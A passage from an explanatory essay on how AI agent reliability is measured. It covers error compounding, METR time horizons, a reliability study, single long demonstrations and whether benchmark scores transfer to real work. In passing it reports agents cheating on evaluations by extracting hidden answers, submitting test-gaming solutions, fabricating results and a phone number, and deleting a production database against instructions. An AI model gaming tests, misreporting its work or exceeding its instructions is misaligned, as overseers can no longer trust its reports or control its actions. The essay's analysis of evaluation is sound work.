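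That difference is too large to be luck, but it comes from one application, and it was fragile. When Mehta added a paragraph asking for attractive visual design, only one of six runs at the higher setting was right the first time. A programmer at the keyboard would barely mind typing one correction, but someone who left the agent to work overnight would find a broken application in the morning.

### How errors add up over many steps

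Agents work in steps, so even a small error rate per step can make them fail often on long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error makes the task fail, then the agent completes the task with probability p^n. For a 20-step task, the agent succeeds 82% of the time if p is 99%, but only 36% of the time if p is 95%. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

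This calculation is popular in arguments about why agents can't do long tasks, but it depends on strong assumptions. The first is that errors at different steps are independent. If an agent gets each step wrong in 5% of runs, but always in the same 5% because it misread the refund policy at the start of those runs, it completes 95% of its tasks. If the errors were instead spread so that every run contained exactly one, it would complete none, which is worse than independence would predict. A 95% success rate per step is therefore compatible with any overall success rate from zero to 95%.

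The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, the rate of unrepaired errors falls from 5% per step to 1%, and the success rate over twenty steps rises from 36% to 82%. How much recovery helps depends on which steps go wrong. An agent that searches for the wrong order number can search again, but if it pays the wrong customer, it may not be able to get the money back.

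There is also no natural way to divide a task into steps. One engineer might count an order look-up as one step and another as four. Testers can better estimate how often an agent finishes a long task by running that task than by multiplying success rates from short ones.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which an agent's success falls to a chosen rate, capture this relation directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

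ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × ln(H / t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, p is the agent's chance of success, H is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is H / 4^(1/β), so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% intervals in brackets.

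| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

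The length of task a model can do depends on the success rate the user needs. The early Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on seventeen-hour tasks (its 50% horizon) and four times in five on three-hour tasks (its 80% horizon). The required success rate can also change which model ranks higher. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the uncertainty intervals are wide enough that neither lead is secure.

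A business would often want a 99% success rate. Extending the fitted curve that far puts the Mythos Preview's horizon at about three and a half minutes. This figure is an extrapolation, and METR declines to report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Still, the drop from seventeen hours to a few minutes gives some idea of how much a claim about task length depends on the success rate required.

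The gap between the horizons is also larger than simple compounding would produce. If every minute carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the table it is between a quarter and a tenth. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ a lot in difficulty. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length.

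The numbers are rough, particularly for the best models. METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions describes about 230 tasks from about 80 families, so the tasks provide less information than 230 unrelated ones would. According to Metavert, only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR marks any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the growth trend is better supported than any single model's horizon.

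Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for the AI barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A model whose time horizon grew from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both horizons grew tenfold.

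Cheating can make a horizon almost meaningless. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert reports that the 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

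*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November 2026 update to its task suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and adds that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR's headline figure is normally the 50% horizon, so the work-week figure probably describes tasks that Astra completes about half the time.

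### Measuring reliability separately from success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measurable dimensions of AI agent reliability that a success rate leaves out. They are based on how aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing assess their systems.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
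| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Accuracy under changed conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 − average of (confidence − result)² |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity |

In the consistency formula, p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Of the two extreme agents with a 60% average, the one that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, and the one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. The full consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order each time, and how much its cost and running time vary.

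An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when customers phrase their requests differently scores 0.9 for robustness. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, with the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. An agent that claims 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but you can't tell from its confidence which requests will fail. The study also scores discrimination separately.

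Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times and tried five rewordings of each instruction. In further runs they made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each run they asked the agent how confident it was. Another language model judged rule violations.

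Overall reliability improved only a little across 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Princeton's online summary of the study describes the gap between pass@k and pass^k as substantial for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

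Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but, surprisingly, many did worse when the instructions were reworded. This matters to a shop because customers phrase the same request in different ways. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained their most common violation.

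### How far to trust the reliability study

These results come from two benchmarks with one harness each. In Starace's experiment, changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's score on harder GAIA questions by at least 14 points, so consistency or robustness might change just as much. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add Claude Code and Codex.

The τ-bench set has only 26 tasks because 24 of the original 50 airline tasks were removed after other researchers found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. With 26 tasks, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of up to 8.5 points, so a modest difference between two models could easily be chance. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and nearly every agent's predictability and safety scores. An agent that is confident in a correct solution looks overconfident if a wrong answer key marks it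 as a failure. Consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve, so faulty tasks can't explain all of the low scores.

Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds on each task half the time should score 0 for outcome consistency, but over five runs it scores 0.2 on average by chance. (An earlier preprint got this calculation wrong, and the published version corrects it.) Where a model allowed it, the researchers also reduced the randomness in its output, which they warn may make agents seem more reliable than they are in normal use.

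The overall score is the easiest part to dispute. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability equally. Taking similar actions makes up a third of the consistency score, and using similar resources makes up another third. Whether the agent reads the policy before or after it looks up the order may matter to an auditor, but not to the customer. Tolerance of broken tools and changed formats makes up two-thirds of the robustness score, and most models were already near the top on both, so they had little room to improve. The overall score could therefore understate the progress that matters to users.

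The measures are also biased in the other direction, because they partly rise with accuracy even though they are supposed to be separate from it. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, its outcome consistency is at least 0.64. An agent with perfect calibration and no discrimination scores 0.76 for predictability at 60% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. Since better accuracy alone should have raised these scores, the small overall gain is harder to dismiss. The individual findings, especially those on repeated runs and rewording, are more useful than the aggregate.

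### Will better models simply become reliable?

Reliability needs to be studied separately from capability as long as models make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability guarantees reliability only at 100% accuracy, which current models don't approach on realistic agent tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on a fixed set of requests that a shop using it can identify, while the other fails on different requests each day.

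The second half of this reply is convincing, but the objection is stronger than the first half suggests. Researchers may keep making benchmarks harder, but a fixed job such as refunding a kettle stays about as hard as it was, and better models do succeed at it more often. On METR's curves, Claude Opus 4.5 has an 80% success rate on 49-minute tasks, and the early Mythos Preview, which is five months newer, has a rate of about 92%. METR also finds that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

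As systems become more capable, they may well become reliable at jobs that stay the same. But once the agent handles kettles, the shop will probably ask it to negotiate with suppliers, and its success rate on that job may be no better than its early rate on refunds. Even at a 99% success rate, an agent that handles 2,000 requests a month fails 20 times, and the rate doesn't measure how serious those failures are.

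### Rare failures that cost a lot

Suppose a shop's refund agent fails on 5% of its 2,000 monthly requests. Each time, it gives up and passes the customer to staff, which costs $5, so its failures cost $500 a month. A second agent would fail on only 0.1% of the same requests, but each time it would drop a decimal point and refund $4,000 for a $40 kettle. Two such mistakes a month would cost $7,920. The shop should prefer the first agent, even though it fails far more often.

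Averaging severity into a score can still hide rare but severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets a safety score of 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%. They therefore leave safety out of the overall score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint. Replit's coding assistant, which they mention, deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and this would count as one failed run in a table of success rates.

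Other industries set separate limits for their worst failures. The US aviation regulator, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Tests of AI agents are far too small to show failure rates that low, since even showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

Besides running tests, the shop can program the harness to block any refund larger than the price of the order, which prevents the $4,000 mistake however often the model attempts it. Testers can then try to break that limit directly instead of waiting for a rare failure to turn up in ordinary runs. This works for failures that someone has anticipated. An agent with access to the whole customer database has many more ways to cause serious harm than one that can only refund a single order.

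### When a person checks the work

How reliable an agent has to be depends on whether a person approves its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues call use with this approval augmentation and use without it automation. They point to coding assistants, which became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the code.

Suppose the shop's agent fails on 200 of 2,000 requests. If staff check every refund before payment and catch four in five mistakes, 40 mistakes still get through. But checking everything may take nearly as long as handling the requests by hand, so the shop would rather have staff check only the requests where the agent's confidence is lowest.

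How much it helps to have staff check an agent's least confident results depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its failures from its successes. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 requests and fails on 200. Staff check the 400 on which it reports the lowest confidence and fix every failure they find. If those 400 include nine-tenths of the failures, staff fix 180. If the agent's confidence has nothing to do with its results, they fix only about 40, and about 160 customers get the wrong outcome. The agent's success rate and the amount of staff work are the same in both cases.

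Reviewers can stop only the mistakes they have the time and information to notice. A draft reply that quotes the wrong policy is easy to catch before anyone sends it. A refund that looks correct but goes to the wrong account is much harder to spot, and the review comes too late if the agent has already sent the money.

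## What does a single long demonstration show?

The shop can test its refund agent thousands of times because each request takes a few minutes and costs little. A large software project might take a team of agents two weeks and cost $20,000. Showing a 99% success rate would take 299 such projects without a failure, at a cost of about $6 million. So there is usually only one attempt by which to judge an agent's work on something this big. Several of the best-known AI results of 2026 are of this kind, including a compiler, a web browser and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

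In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten such projects and called them open-world evaluations. These evaluations test an agent on one or a few long, realistic tasks, and testers judge the agent mainly by reading closely what it did. The agent often works with live services and real people, and testers may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing. No single feature is essential. For example, the compiler project ran in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the outside world, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task that people judged by examining the details rather than by a score.

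### Why test something only once?

Cost is the most obvious reason to run a long demonstration only once. A single success can also warn an assessor that a task has come within reach, even before anyone has measured a success rate.

Open-world evaluations can also cover work that benchmarks leave out. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmark tasks need precise instructions and automatic grading, and that developers can train models on just such tasks. A high score may therefore not carry over to messier work. Testers with only a few runs to assess have time to read the logs, where they may find things that a passing score doesn't show.

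Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) makes a similar case for tasks that are hard to grade, and suggests giving AI work to people who already judge that kind of work by humans. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Testers then don't need to create their own grading method, but the result can only be as good as the judges' usual standards.

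The method also has serious drawbacks. Nobody can repeat a run exactly, and two groups that set nominally the same task may be unable to compare their results. Testers can't rank agents this way, because two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two agents do. When people step in to help, it is hard to tell how much the agent did. Only experts can judge many of the results, and a long run can produce hundreds of millions of tokens of logs, so even careful readers will miss things.

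The environment also changes. An agent that succeeds next year may have found instructions online that didn't exist this year. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing logs so that outsiders can check the analysis, but a later agent may find those logs too.

They also acknowledge that a success under favourable conditions may reveal little about a typical attempt. In tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, for example, research agents sometimes reached competitive solutions, but not consistently. When testers can run more attempts, Kapoor and colleagues suggest reporting the success rate for a given budget, or pass@k for a large k, alongside the best result.

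### An app in the App Store

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the publishing process than in the code. Publishing requires security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page, compliance forms and a review by Apple. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for long tasks, with few changes to the default settings. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

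Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. The team then did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed the faults they found in the harness.

In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went to checking every five minutes whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, the agent began delegating the checks to sub-agents and keeping shorter notes, although nobody had asked it to save money. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

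People stepped in five times. The team classed four interventions as unavoidable, because Apple's rules required a person or the harness had crashed. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent asked for help when it couldn't find login details it had already received. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent found a stored access key that let it keep checking the review.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, a failure that a pass mark would have hidden. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed, since they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has obvious formatting errors. The approval therefore shows that the app met Apple's requirements, but not that it was well made.

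The experiment shows that an agent with this setup could get a simple app into the App Store with one avoidable piece of help. That was reason enough for the team to warn Apple four weeks before publishing. A spammer would pay the setup cost only once and wouldn't need a high success rate. If Apple accepted one submission in ten, the spammer would spend about $250 on building and submitting apps for each one accepted.

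A single successful demonstration shows very little about the agent's success rate. One success in one attempt rules out only rates below about 5%, and only for attempts much like this one. The dry runs don't count as successes, because neither reached Apple's review. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the team couldn't see how the agent would handle a rejection. An agent that handles rejections badly might still publish this app and fail with many others.

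*OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports on ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks from the foundation behind OpenClaw, with short requests and realistic collections of emails, spreadsheets and receipts. On average, even agents with leading models failed to fully complete four tasks in ten. These tasks differ from publishing an app, so the success rate for that remains unknown. But the result suggests how misleading one success could be, because an agent that succeeds six times in ten will usually succeed in a single demonstration.

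### Two research papers

The second experiment in the series ended in failure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. The agent again used OpenClaw, this time with Claude Opus 4.8.

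The agent did the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults on the rented machines. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent. The agent could ask for AI reviews of its drafts. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agent mostly responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats.

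Before sharing any results, the team asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a "weak accept" was 30%, so the rejections surprised few of them. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, and this didn't happen. A single run can be very informative when it contradicts what well-informed people expected.

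The rejections are harder to draw conclusions from, because a better model or harness might have done better. The team tested one alternative by giving one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days instead of leaving money unused, but otherwise it failed in much the same ways. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The team did five runs altogether, two of them pilots, on two questions.

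The paper's subtitle, "Early evidence from two case studies", fits these results, but the headline of the essay version, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is broader than two questions can support. Successes can also be overstated in later accounts. In the same paper, Kirgis and colleagues write that a similar agent had "autonomously built and shipped an iOS app", but they don't mention the avoidable help it received.

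A larger study supports the negative finding. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write 15 papers each, following research directions that scientists at US national laboratories had proposed but not published. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions.

The larger sample also exposed a problem that hardly appeared in the smaller one. In Welleck's study, 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. They noticed five cases in which sub-agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five. The two studies used different tasks and definitions, so both findings may be right. Still, someone who read only the smaller study might trust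 research agents to report their work accurately.

### A compiler, a browser and a web framework

Three software projects from early 2026 attracted a lot of attention, and people disagreed sharply about what they showed.

The first demonstration produced a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can carry out. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents at Anthropic, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote one for C in two weeks without internet access. They produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

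The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini put a great deal of work into the environment around them. He found good test suites, wrote checks and build scripts, and added tests whenever the agents kept making the same kind of mistake. When the agents started on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, all 16 ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having the harness compile most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler written by people, and only the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

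Carlini acknowledges the compiler's limits. The demonstration used GCC's tools for the final stages of building programs, and one part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors still needs GCC. The compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. New features often broke existing ones, and Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations but did not fully succeed.

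After the release, a user reported that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", the tiny program that beginners write first, without extra setup. A compiler that builds Linux can still fail at this if, for example, it works only on machines set up like the one used for testing. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, still called the project a milestone because the AI had kept a whole engineering system coherent.

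The second project was a web browser. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, coordinated hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents for a week. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, including the part that draws web pages. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at between $10,000 and $50,000. At first the agents had no hierarchy and only two or three worked effectively at a time, so they had to be reorganised. The finished browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for ordinary use. One person who tried to build it from the published code reported 32 errors.

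The third was vinext, a new version of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Steve Faulkner, an engineer at Cloudflare, made it with Claude in about a week for $1,100. He reported that it covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface and built websites 4.4 times as fast. Later reviewers found security weaknesses and pointed out that the project relied heavily on earlier human work. Next.js came with extensive tests that specified precisely what the agent had to reproduce. Vinext also runs on Vite, an existing build tool that supplied much of the functionality, so the speed isn't entirely due to the agent's work.

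These projects are good evidence that agents can work productively for days towards a well-specified goal. They are much weaker evidence that the products are fit for use. A usable product has to work on a stranger's computer, withstand attacks, and be simple enough to maintain. Kapoor and colleagues think that much of the disagreement arose because the compiler and browser projects didn't make clear which of these things they were measuring. Carlini described the compiler as a stress test of what models can barely achieve, but people who read a headline about an AI-built compiler are likely to assume they can use it.

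The human-built tests also limit how far the results apply to other projects. Someone who wants an agent to copy a well-documented program can expect similar support, but most projects have no existing program to check the agent's work against. The compiler and vinext projects had this support throughout, so they can't show what the agents would have done without it.

Human guidance can matter just as much. In another project that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, two agents tried to train a small AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both failed and submitted solutions that cheated the test. With human guidance, one of them, Claude Code, succeeded, and the trained model could do calculations that weren't in its training data. A report that described only the successful run and left out the guidance would badly mislead readers about what the agent could do alone.

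Clear feedback may also help explain why agents did so much better on the compiler than on the research papers. A failed test points to a specific problem that the agent can fix before running the test again. A review that recommends rejection may be just as accurate, but the agent still has to work out which experiment to abandon and what to do instead.

Carlini also gave the compiler project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6's compiler could build Linux. This is useful evidence of progress even with few attempts per model, although the tests and harness may have improved along with the models.

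### A shop that changed its results

Repeating a demonstration under new conditions can change what people conclude, as happened with Project Vend. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small automated shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and handled the stock, prices and customers for several weeks. It lost a lot of money because it planned poorly, made up facts and gave excessive discounts. From this run alone, a reader could reasonably have concluded that AI agents couldn't run a shop.

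In the second phase, the companies used newer models and opened more locations, and Kapoor and colleagues report that Anthropic announced a profit every week. This suggested that agents could now run a small shop, but *Wall Street Journal* journalists who had been asked to try to break the system talked Claudius into giving its stock away.

In the second phase, the agent could make money from its usual customers but was still easy to exploit when people set out to manipulate it. A longer run with only friendly customers would have given a more precise estimate of the profits but would not have revealed this weakness. The improvement over the first phase cannot be attributed to a single change, because the models and other conditions changed together.

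Andon Labs then began a third phase with a new Claude-based agent, Luna. It gave Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna's job includes hiring staff, choosing products and designing the brand. The earlier phases provide little evidence of how well an agent will manage employees, because Claudius ran an automated shop.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best argument for taking a single success seriously comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean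 and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it, along with a shorter version of 76,000 lines, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The sample size doesn't matter for the theorem itself, because one proof is enough to establish that the hypothesis is true. The compiler's tests could cover only some of the programs that people might give it, so it could pass 99% of them and still fail on "hello world". A proof covers every case that the theorem describes, and Lean checks the whole argument.

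The proof also establishes that Alpöge and Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis together. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't tell from the proof whether Claude could have found it alone or with a less expert partner.

The proof also cannot show how often such attempts succeed. Suppose each serious attempt at a famous open problem has a 1% chance of success. If researchers make a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If one does, the public sees a correct proof, just as it would if a single attempt with a 90% chance had succeeded.

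Unreported failures also undermine the usual calculation that one success in one attempt rules out success rates below 5%. That calculation assumes that researchers would have reported the attempt even if it had failed. If they report only successes, every reported attempt will be a success, even if nearly all attempts fail.

Estimating a success rate requires deciding what counts as a similar problem and a serious attempt, then counting the failures, including those that researchers abandoned early. A research director needs that estimate to decide whether to spend a year's budget on another famous problem, but a mathematician can use the theorem without it, because earlier failures don't affect whether a checked proof is correct.

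This is true only because the check is so reliable. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and report only the acceptances. Conference reviewers are much less consistent than Lean. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated. If reviewers sometimes accept bad papers, a developer who submits enough of them will probably get one accepted. The unreported rejections would then not only lower the system's success rate but also make it doubtful that the system has ever written a good paper.

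## Do test results carry over to real work?

An agent that succeeds on 90% of well-specified tasks and 40% of messy ones will score 80% on a test in which two tasks in ten are messy. At a company where seven tasks in ten are messy, the same agent will succeed only 55% of the time because the mix of tasks is different.

The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall success rate = sum over task types of (share of that type × success rate on that type)

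This gives success rates of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% on the test and 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40% = 55% on the job. This agent's success rate falls by five percentage points for every ten percentage points of the workload that shift from well-specified to messy tasks.

A buyer who knows its own mix of tasks can therefore reweight a test's success rates for each type to match. The refund shop might sort a month of messages, find that 70% of them leave out the order number or mix up two complaints, and plan for a 55% success rate. If the test had 40 well-specified tasks and 10 messy ones, the original score has a standard error of about 5 points, but the reweighted score has one of about 11 because it depends mostly on the ten messy tasks. A new test with 35 messy tasks and 15 well-specified ones would reduce that to about 6.

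The mix of benchmarks can also decide which model looks better. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On the software engineering version of the index, Astra scores 164 and Fable 167. A company that wants a model mainly for programming could easily pick the wrong one from the overall index.

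### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting works only for types of task that were in the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of 206 tasks in the 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate, so a city council has no success rate to put into the formula for much of its work and can only calculate limits on the overall rate. If a fifth of the work is of an untested type and the agent succeeds on 80% of the rest, the overall rate could be anywhere from 64% to 84%.

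Leaving out a few tasks matters less. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, omitting 16 of the 500 software tasks from its runs could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and probably changes it by much less, since models had already solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

Reweighting also can't correct the result if customers leave out details that the test requests always included, if the grader misses defects, or if the model or harness has changed since the test. The workload may change too, because customers who hear that the agent pays quickly may send it more doubtful claims.

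A more basic problem with many benchmarks is that nobody can say what population their tasks represent. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, meaning the testers chose tasks because they were easy to get. Around half tried to measure an ability with a vague or disputed definition, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

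Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics problems from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score on these problems doesn't predict how a model will do with awkward numbers. The review counts weaknesses in how researchers designed and justified their benchmarks, but it doesn't show that any particular benchmark is misleading about real work. Showing that would require comparing benchmark scores directly with performance on real work.

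### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The best direct comparison so far between test results and real work comes from software. A model passes a SWE-bench task if its patch (proposed code change) passes a set of automatic tests. In a real project, the patch also has to satisfy a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the code.

METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 of its tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

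METR divided every model's acceptance rate by that 68% to account for variation in maintainers' decisions. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

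The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on 47 patches. The Wilson interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could become an adjusted rate anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that a maintainer rated as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so fussiness over small details can't explain most of the gap.

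Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, or didn't properly fix the reported problem even though they passed the tests. The automatic grader rarely failed a good patch. METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 tasks and found a good one in only one task.

METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. The standard error is more than half that difference, and the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR includes only the models that were the best available at their release.

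The study shows that, for these models and this harness, a SWE-bench score of 60% didn't mean that 60% of the patches were ready to merge. The models may still have been capable of writing acceptable code, since the agents got one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks that better prompts might fix many of the quality problems. The models are also more than a year old.

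### Does the tool save an expert any time?

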